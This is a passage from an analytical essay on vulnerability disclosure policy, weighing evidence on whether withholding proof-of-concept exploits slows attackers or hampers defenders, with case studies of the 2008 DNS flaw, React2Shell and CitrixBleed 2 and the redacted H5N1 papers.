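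For many web flaws in open-source software, this is probably close to true already, since triggering the flaw may be all an attacker needs. It is much less true of memory flaws. Counting failed attempts, a kernel crash cost Pu and colleagues about $7, while a working exploit from GPT-5.5 cost about $260, even with the protections off and the triggering input supplied. With the protections on, each surviving exploit cost well over $1,000. A serious criminal could afford that, but most attempts failed regardless of cost, so an attacker targeting one particular flaw can't count on success.

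This suggests withholding the working exploit rather than the cause of the flaw. Once a patch is public, hiding the cause of an open-source flaw adds only a few minutes' work for an attacker's agent, and the same may soon be true of hiding an input that only causes a crash. The steps from the crash to control of a protected system are still hard to rebuild, so leaving them out can delay attackers. In biology, Lewis and colleagues similarly warn about revealing the hardest part.

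Exploits for closed products may be harder to rebuild. All of these tests except Brumley's gave agents software whose source code is public, or at least drew on open-source projects. The door controller's manufacturer presumably keeps its code private, so an agent would have to work from the compiled program, or buy a controller and experiment on it. Brumley and colleagues showed that an exploit can be built from a patch without source code, but there is much less evidence about how well current agents do this. For such products, rebuilding an exploit could still take days or weeks, and the success rates above are a poor guide to how long it would take.

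Before releasing an advisory, a vendor could give an agent the draft, the patch and the vulnerable version, and see whether the agent can rebuild the exploit. Publishers would then not have to rely entirely on guesses like the ones that worried Shostack. Pu and colleagues' results suggest making about three attempts, which was enough to find nearly everything their agent could reproduce. If the agent succeeds in 20 minutes, leaving out the method will hardly delay anyone who has a similar agent.

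A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have a better model, more time or a human expert to help when the agent gets stuck. The best score on CyberGym also rose from about 20% to over 80% within a year, so an exploit that an agent can't rebuild on the day of publication may become easy to rebuild before every owner has installed the patch.

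## Whether withheld exploits slow real attacks

Laboratory tests can time how quickly an agent rebuilds a withheld exploit, but they can't show whether withholding it slows real attackers, who may not bother to rebuild it or may have had it all along. To find out, researchers have to watch attacks on real systems or on honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks.

### Secret, published and patched flaws

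In an early study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attempts to exploit each of 328 flaws picked at random from the CVE catalogue. They used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The raw traffic let them recognise attacks on a flaw that nobody had yet announced. They called a flaw secret if it had neither an announcement nor a patch, published if it had only an announcement, and patched if it had both.

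Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. On average, a secret flaw drew 0.55 attacks per honeypot per day, a published one 0.45 and a patched one 0.07. These averages don't show the effect of publication, because the flaws differed in other ways. Most of the patched ones, for example, had been public for years. Arora and colleagues compared how attacks changed from one period to the next, using the secret flaws as a control group. They estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day, and that a patch for a published flaw removed 0.48.

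Both estimates seem to rest on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the table gives this change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign shrinks the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day, too small to distinguish from chance in such noisy data, and removes the benefit of the patch. A separate regression in the same paper, which allowed for fixed differences between flaws, gave an increase of 0.11 attacks a day after publication and a further 0.17 after a patch. The two methods therefore gave conflicting results on whether a patch lowers or raises the number of attacks.

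Arora and colleagues also recorded whether exploit code, or an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, was public. This is the closest their data come to testing partial disclosure, and they found no detectable effect. But the result is weak evidence either way, because their model already gave almost every attacked flaw its own baseline, which left very little variation for the exploit variable to explain.

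Their most useful finding may be that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but only 16 days after when there was one. They concluded that attackers were learning from the patches. More than twenty years later, Pu and colleagues' agent did the same with Linux patches in minutes.

### What "limited disclosure" meant

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* used far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts recorded at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of known attacks. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. Firms not yet attacked were also more likely to be attacked on any given day. The effect was larger when many other flaws were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because attackers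 took advantage of overworked security staff.

The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the work, found slightly fewer attacks under immediate disclosure and described the increase in the number of targets reached as slight.

Attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. Writing for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham took this as a sign that defenders had put countermeasures in place sooner, so attackers gave up and moved on. They therefore declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better. Full disclosure seems to have shortened both the time attackers needed to rebuild the exploit and the time defenders needed to repair the flaw, and the study can't show which effect mattered more.

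In their data, "limited disclosure" meant coordinated disclosure, where the vendor hears first, and "full disclosure" meant telling everyone at once. Either could include the same amount of detail. A researcher who told the vendor in January and published a complete exploit in April would count as limited disclosure, while one who publicly posted a vague warning without a method on the first day would count as full disclosure.

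An advisory without a PoC differs because it usually comes out with a patch and everyone sees it at the same time. The study does support one assumption behind such advisories, that real attacks start later when attackers get their information later. But it can't show how much of that delay would remain if attackers had the advisory and the patch and lacked only the exploit.

Alerts may also misdate the start of an attack, because an intrusion detection system usually recognises one only after someone has written a signature, a pattern that identifies the attack. If full disclosure helps people write signatures, attacks might appear to start sooner only because defenders notice them sooner.

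### When exploit code appears

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* tested that explanation. Kenna, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse almost 60,000 CVE records from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Better detection probably doesn't explain the difference, because signatures tended to arrive later when the exploit came first. Fewer than 0.2% of all detections also fell on the day a signature went live, when attacks already under way but undetected should have produced many detections.

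Kenna's claim to have ruled out every other explanation is too strong. Flaws whose exploits leak before a patch may already be unusually attractive to attackers. The 98-day figure also depends on how long the analysts kept watching, since the previous edition of the report gave 47 days. Publishing an exploit before there is a patch is also a more drastic step than publishing one afterwards.

In the same data, exploit code was public for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%. So attackers exploited about one in five of the flaws with public code and about one in 40 of the others. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations.

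Publication can't be responsible for all of this. Researchers and attackers both prefer to target popular products, and sometimes the attack comes first and the public code is a copy of it. About two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public exploit code, so withholding it doesn't prevent attacks. Still, the attacks on those flaws mostly stayed small.

Kuki, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) used honeypots to study the life cycle of exploits in *ハニーポットで観測されたエクスプロイトのライフサイクルに関する実態調査*. They found that attacks on a flaw came in phases. At first only a small group of computers attacked. Later someone built the exploit into malware, and the number of attacks rose sharply. When the researchers compared these dates with the appearance of proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) on sites such as GitHub, they found several cases in which a PoC had set off the surge.

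Even with a PoC available, the surge in attacks can take days or weeks. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes six months of data from the security company Trustwave, whose honeypots imitated five kinds of business equipment. Attackers began exploiting one flaw within six days of the PoC's release and another within 17. Three botnets, networks of hijacked computers under common control, made 95% of the exploit attempts. The sample of automated attacks was broad. According to SC Media, the honeypots covered six countries and recorded more than 38,000 internet addresses.

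Neither study tracked similar flaws that never got a proof-of-concept exploit. Honeypots like these also attract indiscriminate attackers, and a spy targeting one ministry has no reason to attack a decoy router in Poland.

### Attackers who were there first

Recent industry figures seem to leave no time for withholding exploits to work. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the mean time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put it at an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives less dramatic figures. Of the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 23.43% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record was published, down from 28.93% in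 2025.

The two companies measure different things:

| | Mandiant | VulnCheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the clock | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE record |
| Where the cases come from | Mainly break-ins that Mandiant investigated | Public and private reports of exploitation from many organisations |
| Earlier figure | Mean of 63 days (2018) | 28.93% on or before publication, median of 120 days (2025) |
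| Latest figure | Mean of −7 days (2025) | 23.43% on or before publication, median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |

A few long-running secret attacks can pull a mean below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days. A lead of 160 days is plausible. Dumitraș, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, helped trace 18 zero-day attacks in data from 11 million computers and found that they lasted a median of eight months before disclosure. The fall from 63 days also means little unless Mandiant counted zero-days the same way throughout.

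Mandiant and VulnCheck also cover different cases. Companies call in Mandiant after serious break-ins, many of them by espionage groups that favour zero-days in network equipment. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list affect content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, and the most frequent first reporter was Patchstack, a WordPress security company. An older analysis gives an even lower figure. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, attackers exploited about 7% of flaws before there was a CVE record, a patch or any public exploit code.

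Withholding exploits could slow more attacks than the headline figures suggest. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the first evidence of exploitation came within a month of publication for another 15% of the flaws, between one month and a year for 32%, and after more than a year for 30%. Some exploitation will have started earlier, because the list records when someone noticed an attack.

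The median may have fallen from 120 to 80 days because there were more new flaws to exploit, even if attackers did not become faster. The number of CVE records grew by 45% from one half-year to the next. With many more new flaws, more of the newly exploited ones will be new, which lowers the median even if attackers work at the same speed. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

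All of these figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, which makes withholding look less effective than it is. If attackers ignore a flaw because no one has published an exploit and rebuilding it is too much trouble, withholding has worked as well as it can, but the flaw never enters the average. New entries on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 amounted to only 1.4% of the CVE records published in that time. Nobody knows how many of the rest escaped attack because no exploit was published, and how many were not worth attacking.

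The figures do show that a substantial minority of attackers start before the public knows about the flaw. Withholding a PoC can't slow them down, and if it delays the repair, it gives them extra days. But they tend to be few, and they have reason to be discreet because a noisy attack may expose the flaw. The PoC matters for the larger group of attackers who start later.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

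In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into computers' numerical addresses. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed in their bank's name to a fake site. Kaminsky told the main vendors privately, and on July 8 they released patches together. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until August 6, when he planned to explain the flaw at the Black Hat security conference.

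The patch revealed little about the flaw, because it made forged answers harder in general instead of correcting one visible mistake. Even so, the details stayed secret for only 13 of the planned 29 days. On July 21 Thomas Dullien, a well-known reverse engineer who was not a DNS specialist, posted a largely correct guess. The security company Matasano, whose staff already knew the details, confirmed them on its blog the same day, apparently by mistake. Matasano soon took the post down, but other people had already copied it.

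Two days later, Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools for security testers, included a working exploit. Before the end of July, attackers tampered with a DNS server at AT&T and diverted web traffic from the company where one of the exploit's authors worked.

Most attackers didn't need to work out the attack themselves, because one expert guessed it, an insider confirmed the guess, and everyone else could read the answer. The 13 days before that were still useful. Among people who checked their DNS server with a tool on Kaminsky's website, the share still exposed fell from 86% in the first days to 52% by July 24. Patching was probably slower across the internet as a whole, since these people had cared enough to run a test.

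### React2Shell

The React2Shell flaw of December 2025 followed a similar course in a little over a day. React is a popular library for building web applications, and the flaw let anyone on the internet run code on an affected server without logging in. Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on November 29, and the patch came out on December 3. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) at first withheld the method to give people time to install the patch.

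React's source code is public, so anyone could read the patch. But the patch ran to about 700 lines, compared with a median of seven changed lines in the CyberGym test, and mixed the fix with many unrelated changes. The security company Miggo believes React's developers padded the patch to gain time. They may also have wanted to strengthen related code. Whatever the reason, the extra changes misled researchers at Miggo and at least one other company.

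AI tools also got the exploit wrong. Within hours, people were posting supposed exploits, many of them AI-generated, that worked only against demonstration servers their creators had made vulnerable in some other way. About twelve hours after disclosure, Davidson warned that these fakes could lead people to think their own servers were safe. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that VulnCheck's staff checked the posted exploits by hand and, by noon on December 10, had accepted 128 and rejected 127.

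The first working PoC came from another researcher, about 30 hours after disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that it worked, and Davidson then published the original exploits too. Counting back from Rapid7's confirmation gives this approximate order of events:

| Hours after disclosure | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Within hours | Cloudflare sees scanning and attempts to exploit the flaw |
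| 12 | Davidson warns about fake exploits |
| 20 | Earliest time stamp on an exploit that VulnCheck later accepted |
| 30 | Rapid7 confirms a working public PoC |
| 39 | An attacker installs a coin miner on a server in a case that JPCERT/CC investigated |
| 48 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited |

The entry at 20 hours is hard to interpret because the timestamp may show when someone opened the page for the exploit, with the working code added later. If the code already worked then, the public had to wait about 20 hours for it instead of 30.

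News reports gave the impression that attackers had not needed a proof-of-concept exploit. Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, reported that Amazon's security team had warned that several China-linked groups began exploiting the flaw within hours. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) also described attempts within hours, some from addresses that the company linked to Asian hacking groups. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had counted 582 million suspicious requests by December 11.

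However, Cloudflare counted attempts rather than break-ins, and its count doesn't separate requests that could have worked from those that couldn't. It also includes harmless checks. Three of the ten most common labels on the counted requests included the name of Assetnote, a security company whose scanner Davidson had recommended for finding unpatched servers, though attackers can run the same scanner or copy its label.

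Rapid7 wrote on December 4, before it had confirmed the PoC, that broad exploitation had not yet begun. By December 8, its honeypots were recording attacks that used the PoC's technique to run malicious commands. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, an account of one compromised server by Japan's computer emergency response team (JPCERT/CC), describes the earliest break-in with a precise time. About nine hours after Rapid7 confirmed the PoC, the first intruder installed a coin miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. More intruders followed over the next two days. The owner found out only when a visitor reported that someone had replaced the website with a warning to install the patch.

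Scanning and attempted attacks came before the working PoC, and the mass attacks came after it. None of these accounts documents a successful break-in before the PoC, but a skilled group may have built a private exploit in the first 30 hours and used it quietly, and the victims might still not know.

### Which attackers lose time

An attacker who already has an exploit loses no time when a publisher withholds one. A capable group that has to build its own probably loses a few hours to a few days if it can read the patch. Such groups were trying to exploit React2Shell from the first day, but the public record can't show when they first succeeded.

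Withholding an exploit does most to slow criminals who copy public code. They had to wait 15 days for a DNS exploit and about 30 hours for React2Shell. They may then need more time to use the code, from nine hours on the Japanese server to 17 days at one of Trustwave's honeypots. They may never attack the many flaws for which no public exploit appears. AI agents could remove this benefit of withholding by letting copiers build their own exploits, but the number of early exploitations stayed steady, so this had probably not happened on a large scale by mid-2026.

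The value of the delay depends on how many owners install the patch in the meantime. In Kenna's data, organisations took 97 days to fix half of their vulnerable systems when the patch came before the exploit code. At a steady pace, they would fix less than 1% in 30 hours and about 10% in 15 days, so a 30-hour delay gives almost no protection against attacks on a routine flaw.

Withholding an exploit can help much more in an emergency. The DNS figures show how quickly people may act when the whole industry tells them to. Before disclosing React2Shell, Meta and the hosting company Vercel also warned infrastructure and firewall providers, so some of them could shield their customers' servers from the moment of disclosure, before the owners had patched them. Thirty hours without a public exploit gave other providers time to add similar protection, and each could cover thousands of servers at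 once.

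## What defenders lose when detail is missing

Defender delay depends on what the defenders are trying to do. Nobody needs to understand an attack to install a patch. Defenders have at least five other jobs, though, and some of them need much more detail:

| Job | What the defender has to know | Level of detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding what to patch first | The product, the effect, and whether attacks have begun | 2 and 3 |
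| Checking whether a system is exposed | The affected versions, or how to test a system from outside | 2 with a login, otherwise part of 5 |
| Writing detection rules | What an attack looks like on the network or in a log | Usually part of 5 |
| Finding out whether one was already attacked | The traces an attack leaves, and records old enough to contain them | Indicators of compromise, or part of 5 |
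| Testing that a fix works | How to attempt the attack | 5 or 6 |

The level of detail needed can also depend on the defender. A building manager can read the version number in the door controller's menu. A consultant who checks 200 buildings and has no password for most of the controllers has to test them from outside by sending something that resembles the attack.

### CitrixBleed 2

Many organisations use Citrix's NetScaler appliances to let staff log in to internal systems remotely. On June 17, 2025, Citrix released a patch for a flaw that let outsiders read fragments of an appliance's memory. The fragments could include session tokens, which a server uses to recognise people who have already logged in. An attacker who steals a token can take over the user's session without a password or a second login code. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that the flaw might affect more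 than 50,000 appliances, and named it CitrixBleed 2 after a similar flaw that attackers had exploited widely in 2023.

Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin for CVE-2025-5349 and CVE-2025-5777* (2025) covered levels two to four. It listed the affected versions and settings and described the cause and effect in one sentence. Citrix changed it only twice in the next 13 months, once to add a link to a blog post and once to make a minor edit.

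On June 26, the security company ReliaQuest reported with "medium confidence" that attackers were using the flaw. The same day, Shetty (2025), NetScaler's senior vice president of engineering, wrote in *NetScaler Critical Security Updates for CVE-2025-6543 and CVE-2025-5777* that Citrix had no evidence of this. He urged owners to install the patch immediately because there was no workaround. Customers could ask Citrix support for indicators of compromise, but these apparently came from attacks on a second NetScaler flaw. Citrix did not offer to investigate break-ins.

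The security company watchTowr, which often publishes exploits, had meanwhile worked out the attack. It gave the details to its customers and to industry bodies, but at first withheld them from the public because many owners had not installed the patch. It published them on July 4 because, according to watchTowr Labs' *How Much More Must We Bleed?* (2025), users had received hardly any of the traces they needed to tell whether someone had attacked them. The post illustrates this with a scenario that watchTowr says is made up but all too familiar. A security team's colleagues insist that their appliances are safe, but the team can't log in to check the version, doesn't know what to search the logs for, and can't get the patch scheduled sooner without evidence.

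watchTowr published the method and a way to test an appliance from outside, but kept back the tool it had used in its own experiments, which had not produced any session tokens. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share CitrixBleed 2 Detection Analysis After Initial Hold*, Andrey Lukashenkov of the vulnerability intelligence firm Vulners said the analysis was not a ready-made exploit but that someone could probably adapt it for attacks. Three days later, Horizon3.ai demonstrated an exploit that stole session tokens, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploits, Technical Details Released for CitrixBleed2 Vulnerability*.

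Also on July 7, the security company GreyNoise wrote a signature for the attack and ran it over traffic its honeypots had already stored. Stone (2025) reports that the earliest match dated from June 23, 11 days before watchTowr published. The attackers had specifically targeted honeypots that imitated NetScaler appliances. CISA contacted GreyNoise on July 9 to confirm the attacks and added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. CyberScoop's *CitrixBleed 2 beckons sweeping alarm as exploits spread across the globe* reported that CISA gave federal agencies 24 hours to patch, compared with the usual 15 days for a critical flaw.

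The attacks had begun even earlier. According to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, Amazon's honeypots recorded attempts to exploit the Citrix flaw before Citrix disclosed it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Record that the company discovered the campaign in May. It is unclear whether Amazon recognised the Citrix flaw then or only in hindsight, as GreyNoise did.

On July 15, *Evaluating NetScaler logs for indicators of attempted exploitation of CVE-2025-5777* (Shetty, 2025) finally told owners what to search for in their logs. It warned that the search would miss some attacks and that an appliance might keep only a few days of logs.

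| Question | June 17 to July 3 | From July 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this appliance have an affected version? | Anyone who could log in to it could check | The same |
| Is it vulnerable, as seen from outside? | watchTowr's customers could test this | Anyone with the skill to run watchTowr's test could find out |
| Is someone attacking it now? | The public had little to go on | GreyNoise had a signature by July 7 |
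| Did someone attack it in June? | The public had little to go on | Citrix's guide helped from July 15, if the logs still existed |

According to SecurityWeek's *CitrixBleed 2*, Beaumont had counted more than 100 victims by mid-July, in sectors including government, finance and education. The attackers profiled their victims carefully, collected data from the stolen sessions and then used ordinary remote administration software to keep their access. The attackers included at least one ransomware group, which Beaumont said had had the exploit since June.

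It is harder to tell how much watchTowr's analysis added to the attacks. The security company Imperva counted 11.5 million attempts between the publication of the exploit and July 11, but there is no earlier count to compare that with. GreyNoise's records allow a comparison because it applied the same signature to old and new traffic. It had seen 22 malicious addresses in all, and 11 of them were active on July 11. Attacks probably increased after publication, though the numbers are small and CISA's announcement on July 10 may also have attracted attackers.

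The flaw remained useful to criminals for at least a year. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported about half a dozen break-ins that followed the same pattern between January and June 2026, including one that ended in ransomware. In July, *Ransomware Groups Turn to Citrix Bleed 2, BYOVD, and Supply Chain Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a second ransomware operation that used the flaw.

### What the missing detail cost

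Owners could install the patch on June 17 without knowing the attack method, but many organisations patch on a schedule and need a reason to act sooner. The strongest reason, CISA's 24-hour order, came only after GreyNoise could recognise the attack.

A mistake at level two can do as much harm as missing detail at level five. Shetty says that the US government's vulnerability database at first wrongly listed the NetScaler's management interface as the vulnerable part. Careful owners keep that interface off the public internet, so some of them may have thought they were safe.

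The missing detail delayed detection by about two weeks. GreyNoise had a signature three days after watchTowr published. If GreyNoise had had the same information on June 17, it could probably have recognised the June 23 attack as it happened.

Owners could permanently lose the ability to find out whether someone had already attacked them. If an appliance kept only a few days of logs and nobody had copied them elsewhere, the traces of an attack on June 23 were gone by July 15. On July 17, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2025) advised organisations to review logs back to early June, which some could no longer do. The calculation with H and R measures defender delay in days and doesn't account for evidence that may disappear during that time.

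The fix was also hard to check. An attacker who had stolen a token before the patch could still use it, so Citrix told customers to end certain kinds of session after patching. Beaumont said that Citrix had left out some kinds and that customers who followed its advice were still at risk. Without the method, customers could not easily find out who was right.

Citrix could have given owners most of what they lacked without publishing an exploit. Its guide of July 15 describes the traces of an attack, and Citrix could probably have written it in June, when it understood the flaw well enough to repair it. The guide would have given attackers a hint, so keeping quiet was reasonable as long as Citrix believed that nobody was attacking. Silence was much harder to justify after ReliaQuest's report on June 26.

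### Why exploit developers publish or hold back

watchTowr's change of mind fits a pattern that Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, found when they interviewed 16 PoC developers on five continents. They concluded that the main influence on disclosure was how the vendor responded. One developer heard nothing useful from Microsoft about a flaw, so he put his script online. A patch arrived three days later, although Microsoft may already have been preparing it.

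Several developers preferred to wait before publishing. One gave users a few months to patch, and another kept fully working exploits back for a year or two. A third had helped write an exploit that reached the wrong people and harmed several organisations, and he later distanced himself from the work. Others held back because of legal risk, exhaustion or worry about their reputation. Another rarely gave his real code even to the vendor, because he had heard of privately reported code appearing online days later.

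The exploit writers wanted to help defenders, but they also enjoyed the work and took pride in it. One said writing a fully weaponized exploit was the most fun, and another said only the code counted. This may help explain why exploit code is easier to find than the log traces NetScaler owners were asking for.

The study had only sixteen volunteers, all men, so it can't show how common any of these views is. It also relies on the men's accounts of their own conduct. Al Alsadi and colleagues checked many of these claims against public records or watched the men demonstrate their exploits, but those checks are better evidence of the men's skills than of their motives.

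### What a public exploit is worth

Even when developers publish, defenders may not be able to use the result. Nearly four in five CVE records have no public PoC, and Dang and colleagues found that the existing PoC reports lacked about 30% of the information needed to understand and reproduce a flaw. More than 90% of the reports had a title, an author and a date, but only 72% named the platform the author had tested, and fewer than 1% explained how to tell whether the attack had worked. Someone testing a fix needs that explanation because a failed attack may mean either that the patch works or that the tester made a mistake.

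Working code seems to help more than written instructions. With extra effort, the researchers in that study reproduced 79 of the 83 flaws whose reports contained code, taking an average of three hours each. They reproduced 39 of the 67 whose reports gave only manual steps, taking an average of 5.5 hours each. The two groups contained different kinds of flaw, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

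Defenders first have to find a PoC that is real. The fake exploits that followed React2Shell were part of a wider problem. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes it from VulnCheck's work. The company's staff reviewed about 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025 and more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026. They used to accept about 51% of the exploit projects they checked on GitHub, but in 2026 they accepted about 45%.

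The most common reason for rejection was that a project contained no exploit. Many of these projects were long AI-written summaries that added nothing to the advisory. The second most common reason was AI-generated code that didn't work. A smaller number of projects were traps for defenders. In one, someone had copied VulnCheck's own scanner, added code that downloaded malware, and uploaded it again.

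Peterson warns that many commercial security products count GitHub exploits as a sign of risk without checking them. A fake exploit can therefore push an unimportant flaw up a company's patching list. VulnCheck sells checked exploit data, so it benefits from this warning, but its examples are persuasive. The acceptance rate makes the situation look somewhat worse for defenders than it is, because VulnCheck also rejects scripts that only test whether a system is vulnerable, which may be exactly what a defender wants.

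### Tools that reveal less than an exploit

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, argues that withholding proof-of-concept code (PoCs) leaves defenders "reacting blindly" while capable attackers build their own exploits. He adds that AI can now turn a public PoC into detection rules within seconds, but gives no measurements. If that is true, a researcher could also generate the rules privately and release them with the patch. How well this would protect the method depends on how much the rules and other defensive tools reveal about it.

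A version check reveals nothing beyond level two. Owners could use the one in Citrix's management console to find out whether their appliances were exposed. It couldn't help someone without access to the appliance, and it couldn't show whether an attack had taken place.

A scanner that works from outside is riskier to publish. Kaminsky's DNS test revealed little about the attack because it looked for a general protection that the patch added, so people could use it while the attack was still secret. CitrixBleed 2 had no similar sign to look for, and watchTowr's test was so close to the attack that publishing it meant publishing most of the method. A company can run a scanner for its customers and keep the code private, but anyone who records the traffic reaching their own appliance can study what the scanner sends.

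Detection rules have the same weakness if they describe the attack itself. Akamai (2025) released a rule for CitrixBleed 2 on July 7, when the method was already public. *Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway CVE-2025-5777*, from the software company Splunk, lists the public analyses and a proof of concept among its references, so Splunk's detection rules probably drew on them. A provider can hide a rule inside a firewall it manages, as some did with React2Shell, but customers then have to trust a rule they can't read.

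Indicators from the later stages of a break-in are the safest to publish. In 2026, the security company Huntress released file hashes and the names of the rogue accounts that intruders created after exploiting CitrixBleed 2, according to IT Security Guru (2026). These reveal almost nothing about the flaw. They worked well in Huntress's cases because the intruders repeated themselves closely. They would have been far less useful against the group that Amazon observed, which wrote its own malware for the Cisco systems it broke into and ran it entirely in memory. Indicators also come only from attacks that someone has already noticed, so defenders can't use them to detect the first one.

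A vendor could therefore have met most of NetScaler owners' needs without releasing an exploit, by giving them a version check, log traces and, once attacks were known, indicators of compromise. McKee's argument is strongest for people who write detection rules or test fixes, because they need the part of the method that partial disclosure leaves out.

### Large teams and small organisations

The people who most need the method are also the best at recovering it. watchTowr worked out CitrixBleed 2 in at most 17 days by comparing the software before and after the patch, although Citrix doesn't publish the source code and the update contained thousands of changes. A large bank may employ people who can do the same, or it can buy the result. During those 17 days, watchTowr's customers could test their appliances while everyone else had to wait. This harm from withholding the method falls mainly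 on organisations with less money.

A school with one IT administrator could not have rebuilt the attack and would have gained little directly from reading the analysis. The participants in Dang and colleagues' study all had more than three years of security experience and still needed several hours for a typical flaw. The administrator would also have to spot the fakes and the malware. Cheap AI agents may eventually do some of this work, but the safeguards on ordinary commercial models can block a defender's request for an exploit as readily as a criminal's.

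Small organisations benefit from public detail mostly through their suppliers. GreyNoise and Akamai turned the CitrixBleed 2 analyses into protection that their customers could use without understanding the flaw. A school is therefore worse off when its firewall company can't get the method, even if nobody at the school would have read it. The school itself needs simpler things from the vendor: a clear version check, a log search it can copy and run, and a complete list of what to do after patching.

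Some owners gain nothing from publication because they don't act on it. The Shadowserver Foundation counted about 1,000 unpatched NetScaler appliances on July 7, 2025, and about 4,700 on July 17. Owners rarely remove a patch, so the increase probably came from better scanning. An owner who had ignored a critical patch for a month was unlikely to study a technical analysis of it, but attackers looking for unpatched appliances had good reason to.

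## Leaving methods out of a biology paper

Biology has few equivalents of the firewall company that a school can rely on to understand a software flaw. When someone reports a more dangerous virus or toxin, the defenders are the laboratories that track outbreaks, design diagnostic tests and check whether existing treatments still work.

An author or editor can leave methods, data or software out of a paper. Removing the methods mainly affects scientists who want to repeat or extend the work. Removing data, such as a genetic sequence or a list of mutations, also affects laboratories that want to recognise the same threat in a patient or a bird. Removing the software from a computational study stops other people from testing their own defences with it. All of these cuts make the paper harder to check. Journals have rarely tried any of them, so most of the evidence comes from three cases: two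 papers on bird flu in 2011, a report of a new toxin in 2013 and a study of AI-designed proteins in 2025.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. By then, two research groups had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. Before either journal published, the US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts.

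In December 2011 the government announced that the board had recommended that the journals print the main finding but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article in which board members explained their unanimous advice. Until these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The board wanted the world to know that it could, so that governments could prepare in case the virus did so naturally, but feared that the details would help someone build such a virus on purpose. The main finding was itself what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but the board judged that the warning was worth the risk.

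The board could only advise. Officials promised to set up a way for people with a legitimate need to get the full text. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to publish shortened versions of the papers if that system existed.

No system for sharing the withheld details of the H5N1 research was ever set up. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and cut versions under tight security and discussed how sharing might work. They had no good answer to who would approve requests, by what criteria, or how the details could reach laboratories around the world and stay confidential. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that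 export rules in the United States and the Netherlands were another obstacle. Such rules usually exempt research that anyone can read, so a version sent privately to foreign scientists might have needed a licence.

The Geneva group also doubted that the cuts would achieve much. The experiments used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, pointed out that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. The group concluded that redaction wasn't viable in this case and that full publication would be better for public health. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, two prominent participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious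 Diseases.

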